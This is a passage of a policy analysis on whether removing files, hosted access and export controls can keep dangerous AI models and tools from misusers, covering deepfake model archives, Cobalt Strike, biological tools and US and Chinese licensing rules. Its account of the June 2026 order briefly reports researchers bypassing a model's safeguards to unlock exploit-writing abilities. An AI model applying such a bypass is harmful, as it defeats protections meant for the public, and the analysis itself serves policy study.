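Users organised an effort to archive the banned models and upload them again. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* report that more than 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face. A Transformer journalist reviewed several of the most prolific uploaders for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, and one of them mentioned the archive project in their profile. Hugging Face had not banned any of these accounts when the article came out, though the journalist had sent it the full list only shortly before. The company replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines.

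Five thousand models are only about 15% of the celebrity models in the Oxford count. More will have reappeared elsewhere, and the people who saved models probably began with those most in demand. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the ban made many models harder to obtain.

*From Celebrities to Anyone*, a 2026 study, examined sexual image models that users of the forum 4chan recommended to one another. It found that 98.7% of the links led to a single archive for models that other platforms had removed. Of the models shared there, 63.0% had disappeared from their original platform at least once and were still available through other links. This shows that one well-known archive can keep many removed models available, but it does not show what share of all removed models survive. Forum users had no reason to post links to files that nobody had saved, and they most needed an archive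 for files that were no longer on the original site.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of models and other resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban. The study treats this as possible displacement, and a single spike can't support a stronger claim. In one conversation that September, a user asked where to find more models than the usual link offered, and another recommended a maker who shared files only through a peer-to-peer network. A few months earlier, the first user could have searched Civitai instead of asking and waiting for a reply.

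Help with finding removed models eventually becomes public. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, cites a list of mirrors (sites that keep copies of another site's files) and a guide, posted on a competing platform, to finding models deleted from Civitai. Search engines also make harmful image tools easier to find. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes a 2025 letter in which 47 state attorneys general complained to Google, Yahoo and Microsoft that searches led users straight to such tools without a warning.

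In July 2026, testers found that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nudes with no need to bypass a safeguard, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Nine tools are a small sample. If the tools run on Hugging Face's own computers, removing them would be more effective than removing a downloadable model.

### Cobalt Strike

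Cobalt Strike is a commercial program from 2012 that imitates an attacker so that companies can test their defences. Its owner, Fortra, checks buyers before selling them a licence. Criminals avoid these checks by downloading pirated copies of older versions from illegal marketplaces (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*).

In 2021, attackers used one of the copies against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80% of its computer system. Microsoft estimated that hackers had used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.

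In 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an association through which health organisations share information about threats, began a joint legal and technical campaign. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes the aim as removing illegal copies of Cobalt Strike so that criminals could no longer use them. In practice, the partners targeted the servers that ran the copies, seizing more than 200 internet domains, generally under American jurisdiction, and sending automated notices to the companies that hosted the servers. Police forces also took part, through Operation Morpheus, which HEAL Security's *Cobalt Strike abuse in the wild drops 80%, says Fortra* links to the campaign.

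In March 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the time from detecting an illegal server to shutting it down fell to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign* traces the 80% to a blog post by two Fortra employees. The other reports repeat Fortra's figure, and none gives an independent count.

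Even if the 80% figure is accurate, the fall may reflect servers being shut down sooner rather than criminals giving up. The number running at any moment depends on how many servers criminals start and how long each one lasts. If criminals start 100 servers a week and each lasts ten weeks, about 1,000 will be running at once. If each lasts only two weeks, about 200 will be running, a fall of 80%, even though criminals are starting as many servers as before. Shutting servers down sooner is still useful, since an attacker who loses a server in the middle of a break-in has to start again. Some criminals may also have hidden their servers better or switched to other attack tools, so their servers would no longer appear in a count of Cobalt Strike servers.

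The campaign against Cobalt Strike did not have to find every stored copy, because an attacker normally has to connect the software to an internet server that investigators can detect and a hosting company can shut down. An image model can't be stopped this way because its owner can run it at home without a connection.

### Casual and determined users

In both cases, removal made people work harder to get a file, which deters some more than others. A curious person may give up when the first search fails, but someone who badly wants the file will ask on a forum, join an archive or pay a criminal marketplace.

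Suppose 1,000 people would download a harmful model from a popular platform, 950 of them casual users and 50 determined ones. If removal deterred 80% of the casual users but only 10% of the determined ones, the number of users would fall from 1,000 to 235. Removal would prevent about three-quarters of the harm if every user did the same amount, but only a tenth if the determined users did all of it. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies measured how many people gave up.

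Sexual deepfakes are closer to the first situation, since one casual user can humiliate a classmate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Many of these deepfakes probably came from simple apps rather than downloaded models, so removing the apps from search results and app stores may help victims more than deleting files from a specialist library.

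A copy on a mirror also gets less useful with age. The original project page has instructions, bug reports and new versions, while a mirror may have only the file. Old code often stops working when the software around it changes. Add-on files for image models each fit a particular base model, so an archive of add-ons for Stable Diffusion is of little use to someone who has moved to Flux. People who want current models need new ones to be published somewhere, which is a good reason to screen uploads. *From Celebrities to Anyone* also recommends prioritizing screening, since deletion can't recall files that people have already copied.

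### Small biological tools

Academic groups usually keep the code for biological design tools on GitHub and sometimes put the weights on Hugging Face or in a university archive. The platforms therefore have much the same powers over these tools as over deepfake software, though different circumstances make removal easier or harder.

| Circumstance | Models of real people | Pirated Cobalt Strike | Small biological tool |
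|---|---|---|---|
| Who presses for removal | Victims, journalists and payment companies | The owner of the software | No obvious party |
| How a moderator recognises a violation | A real person's name or face on the page | An unlicensed server | Expert judgement about biology |
| Who loses if the file goes | Mainly hobbyists | Criminals, since licensed customers keep theirs | Mostly legitimate scientists |
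| Whether others can see the tool in use | No, if it runs at home | Often, because it needs a server | No, if it runs at home or in a laboratory |
| Who keeps copies | Organised fans and archivists | Illegal marketplaces | Laboratories and public code archives |

The second row of the table describes the greatest obstacle. GitHub's test of context works when maintainers advertise a bad purpose or link to an abusive site. But the page of a virus-design tool will describe vaccines or gene therapy, probably truthfully, and link to a journal, so even a careful moderator would find nothing wrong. Platforms would need advice from biologists and a rule that specifies dangerous capabilities instead of bad intentions.

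Removal is more likely to work for an obscure tool than for a popular one. Thousands of people wanted celebrity models, so some of them organised to save the files. A specialised tool for one family of viruses may have a few dozen users, none of whom expects it to disappear. If the author withdrew it within days of releasing it, there might be few copies to worry about. Removal becomes less effective as other laboratories build the tool into their own work and public code archives copy it automatically. Announcing the removal would also tell people which tool an expert had considered dangerous, and some would then look for it. A private request to the author avoids this, but outsiders can't check whether it was justified.

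Removal is also less likely to stop the people biosecurity specialists worry about, because somebody who can use a virus-design tool competently can probably find a fork, write to a former user or rebuild the tool from the paper. It would mostly stop people who wouldn't know what to do with the software and scientists who need it for legitimate projects. AI agents could make removal more useful for a while if they help novices run a tool but look for it only on the main platforms. That benefit would disappear if agents could search the rest of the web.

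Registration suits these tools better than deletion. An academic group can use manual approval on Hugging Face to run a basic form of Carter and Butchello's managed access without paying to host the model, if it turns approval on before the first download. The group would also have to keep the weights out of its GitHub project and the journal's supplementary files, where anyone could download them without approval.

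## Export controls on weights and on hosted access

A laboratory that requires registration to download its weights sets its own terms and can drop them at any time. A government can also bind the developer, by requiring a licence to send a model abroad or share it with foreigners at home. The United States wrote such a rule for model weights in 2025 and applied a licence requirement to two hosted models in 2026, and China has drafted its own rule.

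### What needs an export licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. A company needs a licence if BIS lists the item and restricts its destination, or if the rules restrict the buyer or the purpose. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a confidential letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter. When a company applies, officials examine who would receive the item and why, then approve or refuse the licence.

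Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled design to a Brazilian colleague at the next desk, the design counts as an export to Brazil. Broadly, foreign persons are people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations incorporated elsewhere.

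Published information and software normally fall outside these controls. The exclusion protects free speech, and requiring a licence would achieve nothing if the recipient could download the same file from a public website. The exclusion is awkward for AI, because a developer may need a licence to send private weights to one foreign customer but needs none to post them for the whole world.

### The dispute over encryption in the 1990s

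The United States has tried to control the export of software before. Until late 1996, the State Department listed encryption programs as munitions, under the same regulations as tanks and missiles. Companies could easily export products with short, 40-bit keys, which an attacker could break by trying about a trillion possibilities, but they needed a licence to export products with stronger encryption. The government applied the usual exclusion for published material to printed code, but not to code on a disk or a website.

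In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had exported it illegally, then closed the case in 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997 the developers of a later version legally shipped its code to Europe on paper, and volunteers there scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

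The courts disagreed about whether export controls on encryption code were lawful. Phil Karn, an engineer, had permission to export a textbook that contained encryption code, but the State Department ruled that a disk with the same code needed a licence. A federal judge upheld that ruling in 1996. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled two to one for Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley. The panel held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It found that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The system was unlawful because officials had too much discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

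That opinion has little force as precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court ruled for Peter Junger, a law professor, and also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But under its ruling, the government can still regulate what code does if it can show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. The Supreme Court never took up the question. Since January 2000, people have been able to post encryption source code publicly without a licence, though at first they had to notify the government.

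The episode is a good guide to what happens when someone who has the code wants to publish it. A modern model is too large to print (at 5,000 numbers a page, even 7 billion parameters would fill 1.4 million pages), but its weights can be published on the internet instead. The episode is a poor guide to hosted models, however, because their developers have commercial reasons to keep the weights private and would gain nothing by evading the control.

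### The 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the control also covered the weights of an advanced model that a foreign developer had trained on US-controlled chips, unless the developer published the weights.

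BIS exempted open weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The exemption had little practical effect then, because even the open-weight model trained with the most computing, the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well under half the threshold. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warned that in the longer term a country could escape American licensing by building on open models, so the rule favored the kind of release that no government can supervise.

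The control on weights never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed it as part of a new rule on chips (National Law Review, 2026), though many writers date its end to the 2025 announcement. So there is no record of BIS granting or refusing licences, and no evidence of whether the control would have kept weights from anyone.

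The rule's threshold would have become outdated in any case. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that open-weight models have surpassed the capabilities that regulators tried to restrict, using far less computing than the rule assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold (cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). By the US government's assessment, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 nonetheless matches an American model from early 2026 at cybersecurity.

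### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Three days earlier, the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

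The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. The trigger was the report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious the bypass was. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that a US company had warned senior officials of a bypass that unlocked the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Administration officials also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to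 Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It described the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed as few, minor and already known. The company said the government had given it only spoken evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its faults. It added that other public models could do the same, and that security staff used them for this every day. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this narrow, no company could release a new one. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear criteria and technical evidence.

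Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised the same points on 18 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked who had tested the model, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order, and what would persuade the department to lift it. The answers to the last two questions would show whether the order was a last resort.

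The department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had considered the risk of the model being diverted to people who should not have it, and found the safeguards appropriate. He let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the order until 30 June, when the department withdrew the order completely, 18 days after it began. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the order as revoked on that date.

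In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique but also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic has not said how many more. Programmers use the model for this kind of work all day, so even a small rise in the error rate would interrupt many of them, while the blocked technique gave attackers little help. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

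### Whether a reply from a hosted model is an export

Commerce cited two sources of authority. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

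Both legal grounds were open to question. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but could find no precedent for using that provision against every foreign person in every country, which meant that a Canadian law clerk needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. The members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the government names an emerging technology.

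The larger question is whether a foreigner who types a request and reads the answer has received an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

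Harvard Law Review raises the same doubt based on the wording of the rules. A deemed export requires a "release" that reveals the technology, and someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or code. The government's best reply is that if a rival can extract a model's abilities by training its own model on a huge number of answers, known as distillation, access starts to look like a transfer. But programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and the deemed export rules still don't cover finished programs. A court might treat distillation differently, since Anthropic itself says that foreign laboratories have used Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Even then, the argument would better justify limiting bulk use than banning a foreigner from asking a single question.

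Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a particular answer from a model could instead count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for developing a controlled item. This would at least connect the control to the danger, but the June letter named two models and didn't specify any kind of answer.

A court may not settle these questions soon. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which removed the immediate need for an injunction. Commerce could therefore still use the same legal theory in another letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical features that concern it, in a category of its control list meant for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance whether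 a model needed a licence.

### A fast control with poor aim

The June order is the clearest demonstration so far of how quickly a government can cut off hosted access to AI models. After receiving one letter, Anthropic withdrew two models from users worldwide within hours. When the first LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, Meta asked websites to remove them but could not stop that much weaker model from circulating. The June order worked quickly because it had to reach only one company, which was subject to American law and willing to obey.

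The order was fast but much less accurate. Its wording let Anthropic freely serve only US citizens and lawful residents who were inside the United States, so Anthropic would have had to know each user's location and legal status. An IP address gives a rough location, which a user can disguise, and doesn't show citizenship or residency. An email address and a payment card are not much better. To comply precisely, Anthropic would have had to check users' identity documents for a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

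The order also targeted the risk imprecisely. Amazon's technique bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations. Those organisations were using it to defend their software, and Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber defences of allies abroad. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, but it returned first because the government could list its users by name. Besides catching bad applicants, vetting lets a developer obey a narrow order without shutting everyone out, because the developer knows who its customers are.

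Whether the shutdown prevented any harm depends on disputed facts. If Anthropic is right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have found the same flaws with any of several other models, and the order prevented no harm. If the bypass exposed abilities that only Fable 5 had, taking it offline for two weeks while engineers trained a new classifier could have prevented a great deal of harm. Anthropic's tests on eight other models support its account, and the government has published no tests that support the opposing one. But Anthropic tested only what Amazon's report had shown, and the technique may have been capable of more.

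Shutting down a hosted model can also send users elsewhere. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download on 13 June, the day after the order, and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, a day later. Lawfare regards the timing as deliberate. The models must have been nearly finished before the order, so it can have affected only their release dates and advertising. But businesses that lost Fable 5 overnight had a new reason to prefer a downloaded model, because no government could switch it off.

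### Weights published abroad

American export law can stop a company from sending a model out of the country, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights, and an American who downloads them is importing, not exporting. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing's support for open weights exploits this gap, since the United States has no legal tool for regulating weights once they are public.

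Use of these models is already widespread. Rogin and Frankel reported in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* in August 2026 that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled close to 60% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models. Their share had almost tripled since January. OpenRouter is popular with people who shop around for cheap models, so the figure overstates Chinese models' share of all AI use. Officials in Washington mostly agreed that the spread was a threat but disagreed on how to respond. They were considering limits on American firms' use of Chinese models, which would do nothing about misuse, as Amodei had objected in July.

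Other governments have built on the same files. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that a Japanese government programme helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, whose configuration files show that it derives from DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model derives from Qwen. An American ban on the original models would leave these derivatives in use among close partners.

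### China's draft licence for model weights

China's government is best placed to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, because they could have prevented it. Open release has brought Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill, and it suits firms that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. It also undercuts American companies' prices. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might change the policy, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, since China already monitors its internet closely.

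In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for security and "controllability", which left room for either open release or restrictions. On 8 July, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models. According to CNAS (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. In August, Cheung and Wang expected a tiered policy under which basic models would be released freely, frontier models would need a security review and the most sensitive models would be limited to domestic use.

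On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit some exports outright, including certain AI techniques for generating malicious code. For leading general models it would require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology. A model would qualify by meeting any one of three tests:

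- its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some public measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

No published Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, and only four since mid-2024 had reached the size threshold, including Kimi K3. The ranking test could cover many more, because the draft does not name a ranking body and rankings differ. It could also require a licence for a model because it ranks among the world's safest.

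Like the American rule of 2025, the draft exempts what is already public, so it similarly gives a company with a large model nearly ready a reason to publish before the rules become final. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for later open-source releases. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether these will amount to extra paperwork or give Beijing a new hold over open models. Even if officials granted every licence, they would learn of each release in time to request a delay.

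The rules should affect foreign customers less if they only use a model as a service. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide, explains that the ministries intend to exclude model services from the rules, though a company that installs a covered model on servers abroad would be exporting it. This is nearly the opposite of the June order in Washington.

| | US Diffusion Rule, 2025 | US order to Anthropic, 2026 | Chinese draft, 2026 |
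|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Weights of closed models | Two named models | Weights and other core technology of leading models |
| Threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank |
| Use of a hosted model | Outside the control | Covered | Mostly excluded |
| Published weights | Exempt | Not at issue, as Anthropic keeps its weights private | Exempt if already public, otherwise perhaps an automatic licence |
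| Period in force | Never enforced | 12 to 30 June | Still a draft on 1 December |

Part of the Chinese scheme already binds companies. Since 16 October, they have had to register in advance any export of the 40 technologies, and licensing weights to foreign users counts as an export. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) cautions that the scope of this duty was unsettled a month later. The catalogue was still not final on 1 December, when Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) appeared.

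It is unclear how much the controls are meant to prevent misuse. A ministry spokesperson cited the danger that non-state groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The provision for automatic licences fits that interpretation better, because it would let everyone, including attackers, continue to obtain the most capable open weights.

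*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. It also considers the implications for AI sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to run AI without another country's permission. Japan and Singapore, for example, could keep running the Chinese weights they already have whatever Beijing decided, but they would fall behind if China kept the next versions within the country. The same holds for anyone who wants the weights for an attack, so a stricter Chinese policy would limit what attackers could do in the future without reducing what they can do now.

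### What American controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Under American law, those chokepoints must come before publication. A government could try to limit foreign laboratories' access to the closed models they might distil, although the June order showed how hard it is to sort a provider's users by nationality. It could also require American developers to get a licence before they publish a dangerous model's weights, or restrict the chips foreign developers train on.

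Requiring a licence to publish weights would revive the legal dispute over encryption. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The argument that weights are speech starts from the rulings on source code. Scientists publish weights to share and test ideas, and the court in Junger's case held that a program could be protected even though it also performed a function. The argument against is that programmers can read source code, but nobody can read a model's billions of numbers. The judges who ruled for Bernstein expressly did not decide whether finished programs that only a machine can follow are protected, and weights are closer to those programs than to source code.

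Vagle's position has the advantage that a licensing system need not wait for the courts to decide. The faults that the judges found in the encryption rules suggest that protection would require narrow criteria, a short deadline for officials and a prompt appeal to a court. The June letter had none of these. If weights did count as speech, the government would also have to show, under the test from Junger's case, that its rule reduced a real harm. It would struggle to show this for a model no more capable than one anybody can download from China, but would have a much better case for a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has.

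Controls on chips avoid the question of speech. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of processing power. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022. The rule can also cover chips already installed if their owner starts to rent them out in this way, and exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Because the licence applies to the hardware, BIS does not have to argue, as it did in June, that remote use is an export. The rule may make it slower or more expensive for a Chinese laboratory to train its next large model. It will not stop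 people from running a model they have already downloaded, since one with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, fits in the memory of about 25 H100s.

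## How much time and harm reduction a control buys

Most controls on distribution, like limits on chips, delay access to a capability rather than prevent it permanently. The harm a delay prevents depends on how long it lasts, how many people would have misused the capability in that time, how much it would have helped them, and how many of them the control stops.

A control lasts until people can freely obtain a substitute. An approved user may leak the weights, or a thief may take them. A rival may distil the model, or may publish something equally good from its own research. Someone may also rebuild the tool from the published method. If *t* is the time each of these takes, the control's duration *T* is the shortest of them:

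*T* = min(*t*<sub>leak</sub>, *t*<sub>theft</sub>, *t*<sub>distillation</sub>, *t*<sub>rival</sub>, *t*<sub>rebuilding</sub>)

The harm averted in that period is roughly:

harm averted = attempts per year × uplift × share of misusers stopped × *T* (in years)

Attempts are serious efforts to cause harm, made by people who would use the capability if they could. Uplift is how many percentage points the capability adds to an attempt's chance of success, compared with what those people can already use. The share stopped is the fraction of these people who don't get the capability because the control blocks them and they find no way around it.

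### A worked case

Suppose people make 4 such attempts a year, the capability would add 2 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, the control stops 70% of the misusers, and a free substitute appears after 5 months. The control then averts 4 × 0.02 × 0.7 × 5/12, or about 0.023 successful attacks, which is roughly a 1 in 43 chance of preventing an attack. If the substitute took 12 months, the figure would be 0.056, or about 1 in 18. These inputs are invented, and doubling any one of them doubles the result.

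The delay from a control is hard to lengthen because it ends as soon as any route produces a substitute. Suppose a rival would publish an equally good model after 5 months, while distillation would take 9 months, rebuilding 18, theft 24 and a leak 30. If the developer doubled the time to theft by improving its security, the delay would still be 5 months. Persuading the rival to wait would extend the delay only to 9 months, when distillation would produce a substitute.

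This reasoning is exact only if the developer knows the dates. If the five figures are instead averages, and the events are independent and each has a constant monthly chance of happening, the control's expected duration falls to about 2.3 months, because any of the five could come early. Doubling the average time to theft would add about 3 days, and doubling the rival's average time would add about 20 days. Work on the slower routes would then have some value, but far less than work on the fastest one.

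How long a control lasts also depends on the attacker. A state that steals a model has little reason to publish it, so the theft ends the control for that state but leaves it in place for everyone else. A developer that mainly fears one hostile state should therefore spend money to prevent theft even if an open substitute is only months away, as long as the stolen model would still be better than the substitute.

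### What defenders do with the delay

A patient attacker can wait 5 months and download the substitute. If everyone the control stopped does this and nothing else has changed, the control only delays the 0.023 attacks. If defenders have meanwhile halved the uplift, for example by fixing half of the software flaws that the model could find, the control prevents about 0.012 attacks even if every attacker waits. A few attackers may also lose interest or get arrested during the delay, but a developer can't rely on that.

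Defenders can lose this head start when they publish a fix. The makers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A restricted model may help a software maker find a flaw months early, but once the maker publishes the fix, users have much less time to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw.

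Defenders differ greatly in how fast they can act. In a report by The Next Web, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue's point applies to software that updates itself, because one fix soon protects everyone. Papadatos is right about organisations with old equipment and few technical staff, which may go 5 months without changing anything.

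### How long open-weight rivals take

For general language models, the fastest publicly documented way around a control is usually a rival developer's release of open weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and counted the days since the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This lag rises to an average of six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one, instead of being statistically indistinguishable from it. The closed models led by an average of 8 points, with a 90%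 interval of 7 to 11. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model released three days apart from it in April, scored 159.4.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of benchmark and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, it adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them less well than the developer would.

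A general average may be a poor guide to a particular danger. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, measured the lag in hacking ability with two kinds of test, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 narrow tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

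AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a real company might have. AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
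| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

With the other inputs from the worked case, a lag of 4 to 7 months gives 0.019 to 0.033 attacks averted. The last two rows may differ because the two organisations used different tests and models, rather than because open models have fallen further behind.

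AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities, including biology. Even for hacking, it does not claim that open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports this caution, since Kimi K3, despite its general ability, performed significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

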